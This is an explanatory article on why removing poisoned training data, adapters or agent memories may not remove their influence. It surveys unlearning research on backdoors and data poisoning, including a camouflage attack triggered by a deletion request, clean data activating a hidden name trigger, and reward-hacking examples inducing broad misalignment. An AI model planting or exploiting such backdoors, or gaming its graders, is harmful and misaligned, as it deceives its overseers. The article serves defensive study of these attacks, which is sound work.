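# Why removing a compromised component may not remove its influence on a model

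## What is the difference between removing a component and removing its influence?

When part of an AI system turns out to be bad, the usual repair is to remove it. Engineers delete training examples that an attacker planted, unload a malicious add-on, erase a false record from an assistant's memory, or shut down a program that was passing bad conclusions to others. They can easily check that the part is gone, but removing it does not necessarily undo what it has already done. It may have changed the numbers inside a model, contributed to a summary now stored in another file, or left other programs relying on false information.

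A component is a part of an AI system that its operators can remove separately. The research covers training data, adapters, and agents with their memories. How much of a component's influence is undone by removing it depends on where in the system it acted.

### Where a language model keeps information

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In *AI Meets Brain*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish three places where such a model can hold information. The weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns input into output. They store what the model has learned as statistical tendencies, with no separate entry for each fact, and they stop changing when training ends. The context is the text the model can take in at once, including the user's question, the operator's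 instructions and the conversation so far. External memory is a store outside the weights, such as a database of past conversations, from which software copies records into the context. The model itself carries nothing over from one run to the next, so an assistant that greets a user by name after a month's absence has usually fetched the name from external memory.

Training data affects a model's weights but is not part of the model. A poisoned example is one that someone planted or altered to make the model misbehave. If an engineer deletes it from the data folder after training has finished, all the weights stay the same.

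An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) explains that in LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the common variety, engineers attach the added weights to a frozen base model. If nobody has merged the adapter into the base model, detaching it restores the base model exactly.

Agents are harder to isolate because they act. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that, with little or no human oversight, plans towards goals, carries out multi-step tasks and affects its surroundings, for example by writing files or handing work to other agents. The component to be removed may be the whole agent or a single record in its memory.

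Adapters and agents both leave behind derived artifacts. A derived artifact is anything that a system produced with a component's help and that exists separately from the component, such as a summary, a plan, an inferred fact or another model trained on the component's outputs. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how one event in an agent's work can become a memory entry, then a skill or a workflow rule, and spread to other agents. Each step stores the information in a new form or place, and often gives it more authority.

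### Comparing the repaired system with one that was never exposed

Comparing a system before and after a repair shows that the repair had an effect, but not that it removed enough of the component's influence. That requires comparing the repaired system, R, with N, the system as it would have been if the component had never been there. Residual influence is the difference between R and N.

Researchers first worked out this idea for training data. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen examples had never been in its training data. The chosen examples are the forget set, and the rest of the data is the retain set. N is the model that engineers would get by training from scratch on the retain set alone. This is called the retraining standard. Retraining is often too expensive to be the routine repair, but it defines what a cheaper repair should achieve.

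Training is partly random, which complicates the comparison. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) points out that a random seed controls choices such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, and that two runs on identical data end with slightly different weights. N and R are therefore each a range of possible models, with a probability for each model. The exact form of the definition requires R and N to have the same probability distribution. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds that agreement on a finite list of prompts does not meet this standard.

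The approximate form allows a small gap. *Descent-to-Delete* (2020) contains an early statement of it. For every set of outcomes S:

P(R in S) ≤ e^ε · P(N in S) + δ

P(N in S) ≤ e^ε · P(R in S) + δ

P(R in S) is the probability that the repaired system ends up in the set S, and P(N in S) is the same probability for the system that never had the component. S can be any set, such as all models that obey an attacker's hidden trigger. The number e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon, zero or more) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. If ε is 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so an outcome that occurs in 20% of the possible versions of N may occur in at most 22.1% plus δ of the versions of R. δ (delta) is a fixed amount added to the limit, and it matters most for outcomes that N never produces. If no model without the poison obeys the trigger, the right-hand side of the upper line equals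 δ, so the repaired model may obey the trigger with a probability of at most δ.

The lower line swaps R and N. It covers damage, where the repair destroyed an ability that N would have. When ε and δ are both zero, the two lines together require the probabilities to be equal, which is the exact form again. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), the report on an unlearning competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, ranks competing methods by fixing δ at a small value and computing ε for each. A smaller ε means the repair is closer to retraining.

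Whether a component's influence has been removed also depends on what counts as an outcome. *Descent-to-Delete* allows a guarantee to cover only what the system publishes, even if the unlearning algorithm keeps a hidden internal state that differs from that of a never-exposed system. A stricter version also covers the internal state. A system could therefore pass a test of its answers but fail a test of its weights, and that failure would matter to anyone who planned to train the model further.

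*Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition to agents. It treats a session as a chain of states, in which the agent's software computes each new state from the previous state and a new observation. If unwanted information arrives at step τ, removing only that information from the observations and running the chain again produces a twin agent that never saw it. The repair is exact if the repaired agent's state equals the twin's. When the model chooses its words partly at random, the two agents' future behaviour need only follow nearly the same distribution.

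The analysis also shows which steps may need repair. The agent and its twin are identical up to step τ − 1, so nothing from those steps needs repair. From step τ on, every step reads the whole state, including the unwanted information. Without a way to trace influence word by word, nobody can certify that a later summary or plan is independent of that information, even if it is about another subject.

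### One conclusion with two sources

Suppose an agent that buys equipment for a factory has read two documents about a brand of pump. Document X is a message reporting that the pumps failed a safety test, and document Y contains other information about them. The agent drew conclusion Z, "do not buy these pumps", from both documents and stored it as a note. When the operator learns that a competitor forged X, they delete it. What should happen to Z?

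Whether the note should stay depends on Y. If Y is a recall notice from the regulator, it supports Z on its own, and the note should stay. If Y is a customer's complaint about slow delivery, Z depended on X, and keeping the note in memory preserves the forgery's influence. But an operator who deletes every note that traces back to X will lose Z even when the recall notice is in the files, and the agent may then buy dangerous pumps.

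| | Y is enough for Z | Z needed X |
|---|---|---|
| The note stays | Rightly kept: R matches N | Wrongly kept: residual influence |
| The note goes | Wrongly deleted: R lacks what N has | Rightly deleted: R matches N |

N here is the agent that read only Y. The note looks the same in both cells of the upper row, so its survival alone does not prove residual influence; one also has to know what N would have concluded.

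Real evidence is often less clear-cut. Suppose Y is an engineer's report that is suggestive but not conclusive. Over many runs, N decides against the pumps 60% of the time, while R, with X deleted but some trace of it left, does so 95% of the time. If δ is zero, e^ε must be at least 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, for the outcome "decides against", and at least 0.40/0.05, or 8, for the outcome "does not decide against". The condition has to hold for every set of outcomes, so the larger figure applies and ε must be at least about 2.1. If ε is zero instead, δ must be at least 0.35, the difference between the two rates. Much of R's tendency to decide against the pumps is legitimate, because N shares it, and the rest comes from the forgery.

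*Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) discusses the rule behind the pump example, as applied to software that records the reasons for each of its conclusions. Under the approach Doyle defends, the system keeps a conclusion after losing one justification if an independent one remains, and drops it when the last one is gone. Each conclusion must also rest on at least one argument that isn't circular. So if Y is a summary that an agent wrote after reading X, Y is not a second source, however official it looks. The rival view in the essay, the coherence approach, lets a system keep any belief that fits its other beliefs, whatever the belief's origin. On that view, the note about the pumps could remain after the forgery is removed without anyone having made a mistake.

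Database engineers face the same problem when they delete a fact that software has already used to compute others. Adding a fact is fairly simple, according to *Optimised Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations* (2017), but after a deletion the software has to check whether the dependent facts still follow from other facts. The Delete/Rederive algorithm first deletes all the dependent facts, even those that may still hold, and then restores the ones that the remaining facts support.

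A trained model can also be right about some examples after their influence has been perfectly removed. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of removing two circles and a star from a data set of shapes. Retraining the model without them removes their influence perfectly, but the model still recognises the two circles because plenty of other circles remain in the data. It fails on the star because few other stars remain.

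Not everyone who asks for a removal wants this. Triantafillou and colleagues propose the name "untraining" for undoing the effect of particular examples. They would keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, in which case N is a model never trained on any instance of it. The distinction matters for poisoning because, if investigators find only half of an attacker's examples, a model retrained without that half fully meets the standard for untraining but may still contain the attacker's behaviour.

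The same difficulty arises with secrets. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) places 456 secrets in long conversations. Each secret is stated directly and is also implied by, on average, about sixteen minimal combinations of other messages. For example, a contract may name a firm, a filing may name the firm's owner, and a dinner booking may name the owner's spouse. To make the secret underivable, a deletion has to remove the direct statement and at least one message from every combination. If only the direct statement is deleted, the agent could still work out the secret. By the definition above, this is not residual influence of the statement, because an agent that never saw it could do the same, but the result is unlikely to satisfy a user who asked the agent to forget the secret.

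### How influence outlives its source

A component's influence can outlast its removal in several ways. Training spreads the effect of an example across many weights, which keep their values after the example is removed. A system can infer a withdrawn claim again from facts it retained, and this counts as residual influence when some of those facts came from the component. Summaries, plans and other artifacts derived from the component still contain its content if nobody deletes them. Other agents may have adopted the component's conclusions, and other models may have trained on its outputs.

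The route through the weights is easy to underrate because testers naturally start with the deleted example. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024) points out that most tests of unlearning measure direct influence, meaning how the model responds to the example that engineers removed. Poison is meant to work indirectly, by changing the model's answers to other inputs, which the attacker may not send until much later.

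Confirming that a component has been deleted therefore does not show that its influence is gone. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a user's old address passes from a record into a profile summary, and from the summary into a stored reply. Checking that the record is gone does not reveal whether the address remains in the summary or the reply. Searching the whole store for the address would find both, but it would miss a sentence saying that the user lives opposite the old station. Yao and colleagues encountered this problem in their experiments when an agent's own summary restated deleted information in words that no list of forbidden phrases covered. Xu and colleagues distinguish readable content from traces that steer decisions and traces that allow someone to reconstruct the original. A text search can find only some of the readable content and neither kind of trace.

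Testers can check for remaining influence by comparing the repaired system with a never-exposed control, a matched system that never encountered the component but otherwise went through the same treatment. The control is a stand-in for N that they can actually run. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) pairs an agent that saw a secret and then lost the record with an agent that saw a neutral message instead. If both agents give the secret equally often, they are guessing or using background knowledge, but if only the agent that once saw the secret can give it, the exposure is the cause. The control also helps testers detect excessive deletion, because it shows what the repaired system should still be able to do.

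Experimenters can build such a control because they plant the component themselves. After a real incident, operators usually have no N (if they did, they could switch to it), so they have to estimate what N would have done or partly rebuild it. Even a good control covers only the questions someone thought to ask. Showing recovery also takes more evidence than showing an attack, as Chen and colleagues observe of attacks on agents: one working path shows that an attack succeeds, but a claim of recovery has to cover every place where the influence might become active again.

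## Can the effect of poisoned examples be taken out of a trained model?

Most unlearning methods are designed to get nearly the same result as retraining with a fraction of the computation. Researchers have tested many of these methods on poisoned data, mostly in image classifiers and small language models. The methods usually leave some of the poison's effect in the model, and how much depends heavily on the kind of attack.

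### How unlearning methods change the weights

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024, revised January 2026), Pawelczyk and colleagues compare eight unlearning methods that together cover the main approaches.

All but one build on the way models learn in the first place. The loss is a number that measures how far a model's answers are from the right ones. Its gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights makes the loss rise fastest, so each training step moves the weights a little in the opposite direction. If θ stands for the weights, t for the step, η for the step size and L for the loss, the rule is:

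θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · ∇L(θ(t))

Gradient descent, the simplest unlearning method, continues training the model on the retain set alone. When the forget set is a tiny share of the data, the best weights with and without it should be close together, so a little more training should be enough to get from one to the other. The method doesn't use the poisoned examples and relies on clean data to overwrite their effect. Noisy gradient descent is the same procedure with random noise added to every step.

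Gradient ascent works on the forget set and reverses the sign:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + η · ∇L_forget(θ(t))

Each step of gradient ascent increases the model's loss on the examples it is supposed to forget. This loss has no upper limit, so someone must decide when to stop. The model also tends to get worse at ordinary inputs, because the same weights handle them. NegGrad+ is a gentler version that combines the loss on the examples to retain with the loss on those to forget, minimising β · L_retain − (1 − β) · L_forget. Pawelczyk and colleagues set β to 0.999, which puts nearly all the emphasis on preserving performance on the retained examples.

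A neural network processes its input in a series of layers, and two of the methods save computation by changing only the last few. EUk resets the last k layers to random values and trains them again on the retain set. CFk continues training those layers from their current values. Both leave the earlier layers unchanged, so any effect the poison had on those layers remains.

SCRUB trains a student model to replace the poisoned model, which serves as a fixed teacher. The student is trained to match the teacher's output probabilities on the retain set and to depart from them on the forget set. Training minimises D_retain + L_retain − D_forget, where D measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and L is the ordinary task loss.

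Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) involves no further training. It estimates how important each weight is for the forget set and for the training data as a whole, then shrinks the weights that matter far more for the forget set. The larger the ratio between the two estimates, the more the weight shrinks. At one common-sense setting, a weight that is 100 times as important for the forget set as for the whole training data would fall to a hundredth of its value.

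### Testing eight methods with all the poison identified

Pawelczyk and colleagues made the task fairly easy. They gave every method up to 10% of the computing used in the original training, along with the complete list of poisoned examples, which investigators of a real attack would be unlikely to have.

The tests used two models. One was ResNet-18, a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 training pictures in ten classes. The other was GPT-2, a language model from 2019, in a version with 355 million weights. It was trained further on 25,000 film reviews to judge whether a review was positive or negative. Poisoned examples made up roughly 1.5% to 2.5% of the training data. The results are averages over eight runs for pictures and five for text.

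The attacks had different aims. An indiscriminate attack lowers the model's accuracy on everything. A targeted attack makes the model misclassify one particular picture by very slightly altering other training pictures while leaving their labels correct. For the film reviews, the researchers planted a backdoor triggered by the word "Disney" by changing the labels on all 355 training reviews that contained it. They also designed a harmless poison that works as a tracer.

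#### The Gaussian test

The tracer is random noise from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. The test goes as follows:

1. Pick some training examples at random and add a different pattern of noise, ξ, to each. In a picture the noise is too faint to notice. In text it goes into the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. Keep a record of every pattern.
2. Train the model on the noisy versions. Each training step depends slightly on the noise, so the weights pick up a trace of it.
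3. Run the unlearning method with the noisy examples as the forget set.
4. Take the clean original of each example and compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For a picture, g lists how much the loss would change if each pixel changed a little.
5. Compute the score I = (g · ξ) / (s · ‖g‖), where s is the standard deviation of the noise and ‖g‖ is the length of g.

The product g · ξ multiplies the gradient and the noise entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is far from zero when the two line up. Dividing by s and ‖g‖ puts all the scores on the same scale. If the model does not depend on the noise, the scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whatever the model is. If the mean is not 0, the model still depends on noise whose influence should have been removed.

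In one run with 750 noisy pictures, fresh noise not used in training gave a mean score of 0.013. The noise used in training shifted the mean by 0.346, and after noisy gradient descent the shift was still 0.234, about two-thirds as large. That is too small to tell much from a single picture, but chance would usually move the average of 750 scores only about 0.04 from zero.

The researchers also turn the scores into a detection rate. They set a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of fresh noise patterns and count how many of the forgotten ones it flags. After perfect unlearning that share should also be 1%. These are the results for ResNet-18 with 1.5% of the pictures poisoned:

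| Method | Forgotten examples flagged | Accuracy on test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 2.8% | – |
| Gradient descent | 2.8% | 90.2% |
| CFk | 2.7% | 90.2% |
| EUk | 2.6% | 88.8% |
| NegGrad+ | 2.4% | 85.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.8% | 62.1% |
| Noisy gradient descent | 1.5% | 87.3% |
| Retraining | 1.0% (expected) | 89.9% |

Gradient descent, which continues training on clean data, kept the model accurate but removed none of the trace. Gradient ascent removed more than half of the excess but left a model that misclassified more than a third of the pictures. Noisy gradient descent did best and lowered accuracy by less than three points.

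Membership inference, a more common test, would have missed all this. In its standard form, it classifies an example as training data if the model's loss on that example is low. On these models, it was hardly better than chance at low false-alarm rates even before any unlearning. Most of the unlearning methods therefore passed, and an auditor using only this test would have concluded that they worked.

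The poison was harder to detect in GPT-2. With 2.5% of the reviews poisoned and a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of fresh noise, the test flagged 14.3% of the examples meant to be forgotten before unlearning and 11.0% after noisy gradient descent. The second figure is close to the ideal of 10%, but the model's accuracy ended at 81.4%, compared with 88.5% for a retrained model.

#### Results for the harmful attacks

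The indiscriminate attack was the easiest to reverse. With 1,250 poisoned pictures, ResNet-18's accuracy was 69.6%, and retraining without them gave 89.2%. Ten more passes over the clean data brought the poisoned model up to 86.7%, recovering 87% of the accuracy lost to the poisoning. SCRUB reached 84.2%, though the paper's discussion describes it as failing completely against this attack, which seems inconsistent with the paper's own figures. Other methods made the poisoned model worse. CFk lowered its accuracy to 63.8% and EUk to 43.3%, while gradient ascent and NegGrad+ lowered it to 10%, the level of random guessing.

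None of the methods came close to matching retraining against the targeted attack on pictures. Gradient ascent weakened the attack somewhat but lowered accuracy by well over ten points. The attack itself failed on 71% of the pictures the researchers aimed it at, so only the remaining cases are evidence about unlearning. The "Disney" backdoor in GPT-2 also survived. EUk, which had done reasonably well against the Gaussian noise in GPT-2, reduced accuracy to zero when the model had to write its answer as text. The researchers suspect that resetting the last layers wrecks a model's ability to produce language.

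So a method that works against one attack may be useless against another, and success with pictures doesn't carry over to text. The results are good evidence that these methods can fail, but both models are much smaller than the language models of 2026, so the results provide little evidence of how often the methods would fail on those.

#### Why the methods fail

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two explanations, which they tested on simpler models where it is possible to calculate the best weights exactly.

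One reason poisoned examples are hard to remove is the size of the change needed in the model's weights. Researchers trained a basic classifier on the features that ResNet-18 extracts from pictures, and compared its weights with and without 384 poisoned examples. They then did the same with 384 ordinary examples. Removing the poisoned examples required a much larger change. A removal method limited to a tenth of the computing used for the original training may run out of steps before it completes that change.

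The other difficulty is the direction in which the weights have to move. In an artificial regression problem with 10,000 data points, they added 1,000 poisoned ones and calculated the direction the weights would have to move to undo the damage. Training steps on clean data were almost at right angles to that direction. More training on clean examples therefore moves the weights sideways, however long it continues, and only a method that uses the poisoned examples can move them back.

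The second explanation fits the targeted attack fairly well. It fits the indiscriminate attack less well, because continued training on clean data repaired most of the damage in ResNet-18. The regression experiment also used indiscriminate poison, so simple models may not be a reliable guide to the geometry of deep networks.

### Finding only part of the poison

Investigators seldom have a complete list of the poisoned examples. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, tested how well unlearning methods work when only some of them have been found. They put a small white patch in the corner of 500 CIFAR-10 training pictures, 1% of the total, and gave all 500 the same wrong label. A model trained on this data assigns that label to almost any picture with the patch. The researchers then gave each unlearning method a random selection of the poisoned pictures, ranging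 from 10% to all of them, and measured how well the repaired model classified new pictures with the patch.

Retraining from scratch without the known poison brought no improvement until investigators had found at least 80% of it. Even at 80%, the about 100 poisoned pictures left in the data were enough to teach the new model the backdoor. Results were similar when the researchers poisoned only 0.2% of the data. Gradient descent and SCRUB, which also treat the remaining data as clean, did poorly too. SSD, however, restored the model's accuracy on pictures with the patch when given only 10% of the poison, or 50 pictures.

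SSD, a quick edit to the trained model, can remove the effect of poisoned pictures better than retraining, the standard by which people judge unlearning. Retraining leaves out the 50 known pictures but still uses the other 450. SSD uses the 50 as a sample to find the weights that connect the patch with the wrong label. All 500 pictures act through much the same weights, so shrinking those weights also removes the influence of the 450 that nobody has found. Schemes that split up the training data so that retraining takes less compute have the same problem as full retraining, because they still train on any poison that nobody has found.

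Goel and colleagues checked this explanation by comparing each weight's importance for the forget set with its importance for the retain set. In the poisoned model, a few weights were up to 800 times as important for the forget set. They then swapped the labels on half the cat pictures and half the dog pictures. No weight in the resulting model had a ratio above 200, and the confusion seems to be spread over many weights. SSD removed none of it, whereas retraining worked steadily better as investigators found more of the mislabelled pictures.

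SSD also reduced accuracy on pictures without the patch, by 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 (from 90.5%) and by 3.3 points on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. The experiment assumed that the known examples were a random sample of the poison. An attacker who used several triggers could make sure that examples of one revealed little about the others.

Later evidence on SSD is mixed. Schoepf and colleagues (2024) found that SSD and its variants also removed two other backdoors, one using a wave pattern over the whole picture and the other a patch that changed position. Yet SSD failed the Gaussian test at every setting that Pawelczyk and colleagues tried, even with all the poison identified. Pawelczyk and colleagues, who discuss the earlier result, attribute the difference to their attacks being more adversarial. The difference also fits how SSD works, since a patch gives the model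 one simple rule to learn, whereas the noise is different in every picture, so there is no such rule.

*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) still describes existing methods as getting rapidly worse when investigators have found less than 80% of the manipulated data, though it cites the earlier experiments for this and adds no new ones. The 80% threshold is not necessarily constant, because the effect may depend on the number of poisoned examples left and not their share. According to *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, regardless of the amount of clean data. If that holds generally, and an attacker planted 1,000 documents, the 300 left after investigators deleted 700 would still be enough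 to plant a backdoor.

#### Tracing poison from its effects

Another approach is to find more of the poison before trying to remove it. *Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from a single picture that the poisoned model gets wrong. This is realistic because a strange output is often the first sign of an attack.

Li and colleagues' method uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular prediction. The estimate combines the gradient for the training example, the gradient for the test picture, and a matrix that describes how the loss curves around the current weights. Influence functions alone were poor at identifying the poisoned examples, so the method also changes the test picture in several ways, for example by blurring or rotating it and pairing it with a random label, and recalculates the influences each time. The influence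 of poisoned examples drops under nearly every change, because each change breaks the link between the poison and the wrong answer. The influence of clean examples rises or falls with no clear pattern. The method flags an example if its influence drops sharply under enough of the changes, and the engineer then unlearns all the flagged examples.

The researchers tested this on ResNet-18 against three attacks: a visible patch, an imperceptible pattern over the whole picture, and the kind of targeted attack that Pawelczyk and colleagues had used. For most attacks, they poisoned 500 of the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10, or 125 of those in CIFAR-100. Their way of detecting poison led to better unlearning than five others in every setting. Retraining without the flagged pictures removed the attack and kept the model accurate.

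Their comparison of repair methods had more favourable results than the one by Pawelczyk and colleagues. SCRUB and SSD could both remove poison if the list of flagged pictures was reasonably accurate, but they did a lot of damage when it included many clean pictures. Retraining and further training on the unflagged data worked well despite such mistakes. This makes sense, because losing a few hundred good pictures out of 50,000 hardly affects a model that trains on the rest, while reversing what the model learned from those pictures does real harm.

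*MUBox* (2025), a framework for comparing unlearning methods, also reports mixed results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 when all the poisoned examples were identified. Some methods could undo an attack that gave training pictures the wrong labels, but one of them, PGU, no longer kept the model accurate when the number of mislabelled pictures rose from 2,500 to 5,000. Success against backdoors also varied widely with the type of attack and its settings.

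### When a deletion sets off the attack

Deleting training data can also create a problem that wasn't there before. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack in which the attacker adds two small groups of pictures to the training data. One group, the poison, would make the model misclassify a particular picture, but the other, the camouflage, cancels that effect. A model trained on both behaves normally and passes its tests. Later the attacker asks the operator to delete the camouflage, perhaps under a privacy law that gives people the right to have their data erased. When the operator deletes it and retrains the model, the poison takes effect.

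The simplest version shows the principle. Suppose a model sorts pictures into two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, by giving each picture x a score f(x), and suppose the loss on each picture is −y · f(x). If the training data contains a picture and an exact copy with the opposite label, their combined loss is:

−y · f(x) + y · f(x) = 0

This is zero for any weights, so the pair has no effect on training. If someone deletes one of the two, the other has its full effect. Anyone checking the data would notice identical pictures with opposite labels, so for neural networks Di and colleagues use correctly labelled pictures with changes too small to see. The effects of these pictures cancel only approximately.

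The attack was tested on six kinds of image network trained on CIFAR-10, with poison and camouflage each equal to 0.6% of the data. When the poison worked, the camouflage hid it at least 70% of the time in four of the networks and about 30% of the time in the other two. On two sets of more detailed photographs, the poison worked in only 25% to 50% of trials, and there were only five trials for each combination. But an attacker can test versions in private and use one that works. If each version has a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten works is almost 90%.

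The operator in these experiments carried out the deletion correctly. The main tests retrained the model in full, so the deleted pictures no longer influenced it, and it matched a model trained without them. The harm came from the poison still in the data. Even perfect unlearning does not protect a model if it removes the wrong component, and a better unlearning method would only carry out the attacker's request more faithfully. An operator could still catch the problem by testing the model again after the deletion, but would have to know which picture to test.

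### When clean data strengthens the poison

Mixing in clean data often helps counter poisoned examples, but not always. According to Clarke and colleagues, earlier research found that clean data sometimes weakens poison and sometimes makes no difference. Their own experiments, published in November 2026, show that it can also activate poison that previously had no effect.

The researchers began with Qwen3-8B, an open language model with about 8 billion weights. They instructed one copy, the teacher, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only answers that were plain lists of whole numbers, so the data contained no German. A student model trained on such data can still pick up the teacher's habits if it starts from the same weights, an effect known as subliminal learning. But a student trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered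 in German.

The researchers then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 others, which the model had written for other users without the instruction about German. A student trained on the mixture used German to answer 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael, and none that mentioned another name or no name. In Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from Google, the rate rose from 0% to 98.7%. Longer training doesn't explain the increase, because training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German. A shortage of poisoned lists doesn't explain the earlier lack of German either, because training on twenty times as many, with no clean ones, gave a rate of 4% at most.

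In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears together with the task of continuing a list of numbers, so the data doesn't show which of the two goes with German. Training on these lists alone links German to the task because that link is easier to learn, and this has no visible effect in ordinary conversation. Adding clean lists, which contain the same task without German, rules out the task and leaves the name as the explanation.

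Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model. The share of the teacher's habit that the student shows when the trigger is present is:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c))

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the habit to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and c is much larger than a. If a = 50 and c = 1,500, then 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%, and adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises L to 76%. These figures resemble the measured ones, but they are not independent support for the idea, because the researchers chose the constants to illustrate it.

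The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. In another experiment, the poisoned examples were 600 questions about birds from a user named Michael, answered with names that have been out of use since the nineteenth century. Adding 20,000 questions from other users, answered with names still in use, raised the share of Qwen3-8B's answers to Michael that sounded like a nineteenth-century person from 8.1% to 71.9%. The software that graded the answers was rather lenient, so these rates may be too high.

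A third experiment is closer to a real safety problem. Its poisoned examples showed an assistant, told to care only about passing, exploiting flaws in how its work was graded. A model trained on these examples alone gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time with that instruction, compared with 4.3% for the model before this training. When only 20% of the examples were poisoned and the rest were clean answers to similar tasks, the rate was 15.7% with that instruction and 4.5% with an ordinary one.

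Clean data has to resemble the poison to have this effect. When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German disappeared, and when they replaced half, it became less frequent. Without the name in the prompts, there was no effect.

When someone repairs a model, the data that replaces the deleted examples is more of a danger than the deletion itself. In the statistical model, deleting poisoned examples and changing nothing else always weakens the trigger. If 500 of the 5,000 poisoned lists remain alongside 100,000 clean ones, L falls from 76% to 25%. But if an engineer deletes most of the poison and replaces it with clean examples of the same task, those examples could supply the contrast that the undiscovered poison needs. Clarke and colleagues did not test this sequence. They trained on poisoned and clean data together, whereas unlearning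 by gradient descent adds the clean data afterwards. Their results do count against looking for poison by training a model on a suspicious batch of data by itself and seeing whether anything goes wrong.

According to Clarke and colleagues, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) took language models that had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of bad examples and trained them further on helpful and harmless data. The models then behaved well on ordinary prompts, but the misalignment came back when a prompt contained cues resembling the original bad examples.

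## Why can an erased claim return from what the model still knows?

A factual claim is harder to isolate than a backdoor, which ties a trigger to a response, because a model that has learned a claim usually knows related facts too. After the claim is erased, the model may still know enough to work it out again. For example, if someone erases the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano, the model could infer it from the crater at the summit and from how craters form. Conclusions that rest on the claim may also remain after the claim is gone. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* that these two problems run in opposite directions. The first requires tracing a fact back to its premises, and the second requires following a changed premise forward to its consequences.

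### Deep unlearning

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the first problem an exact form. Let K be the facts a model knows, R a set of inference rules, and U the facts that an unlearning method removes. The deductive closure of a set of facts, written Ω, contains those facts and everything that the rules can derive from them, in any number of steps. A method deeply unlearns a target fact k if

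k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

where K \ U means the facts in K that are not in U. In other words, k must not follow from what is left.

Suppose a model knows four facts about a family:

- T, the target: Ada's mother is Beth.
- F: Ada's father is Carl.
- W: Carl's wife is Beth.
- H: Beth's husband is Carl.

There are two rules. A father's wife is the mother of his child, and if Carl is Beth's husband, then Beth is Carl's wife.

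| Facts removed | Does T still follow? | Kind of removal |
|---|---|---|
| T | Yes, from F and W | Superficial |
| T, W | Yes: H restores W, and F and W give T | Still not enough |
| T, F, W, H | No | Sufficient, but more than necessary |
| T, W, H | No | Minimal |
| T, F | No | Minimal, and the smallest |

A removal is minimal if T no longer follows from the remaining facts, but would follow again if any one of the removed facts were put back. T can have several minimal removals of different sizes.

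Wu and colleagues score unlearning methods on recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of facts in a minimal removal that the method removed, measured against the minimal removal it came closest to completing. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that minimal removal that the method left intact. If a method removes T and W but not H from the minimal removal T, W, H, its recall is two-thirds. T still follows from the remaining facts, as it does whenever recall is below 1.

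To test a repair, researchers trained four language models, with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people. The rule set had 48 rules. They applied gradient ascent and three other unlearning methods to 55 of the family facts, one at a time.

Gradient ascent could erase the target itself with little other damage, but no method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. The best result was for gradient ascent on Llama2-7b, which lost 23% of the other facts, or about 160, to reach a recall of at least 0.8 for one target. Even then, the target might still be deducible from the facts that remained. Deep unlearning is difficult partly because it can mean removing more than ten facts to unlearn one family fact.

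The test checks whether the target follows from what the model knows, not whether the model actually makes the inference. Models can sometimes do so on their own. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer further questions about it, without writing out any reasoning. A user can also supply the steps. In an example from *ThinkEval* (2025), a direct question no longer produces an edited-out fact, but a series of three questions recovers it.

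### Looking for erased claims indirectly

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) later tested unlearning on real facts, whose connections are often looser than rules about families. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, they applied five unlearning methods to 200 encyclopedia facts in each of two models. They then asked each model about related facts up to three steps from the target fact and kept those it affirmed with enough confidence. A second language model rated from 0 to 5 how surely the target fact followed from them. Judged by the drop in this rating, unlearning usually looked at least 20% less effective than when the researchers tested the target fact alone.

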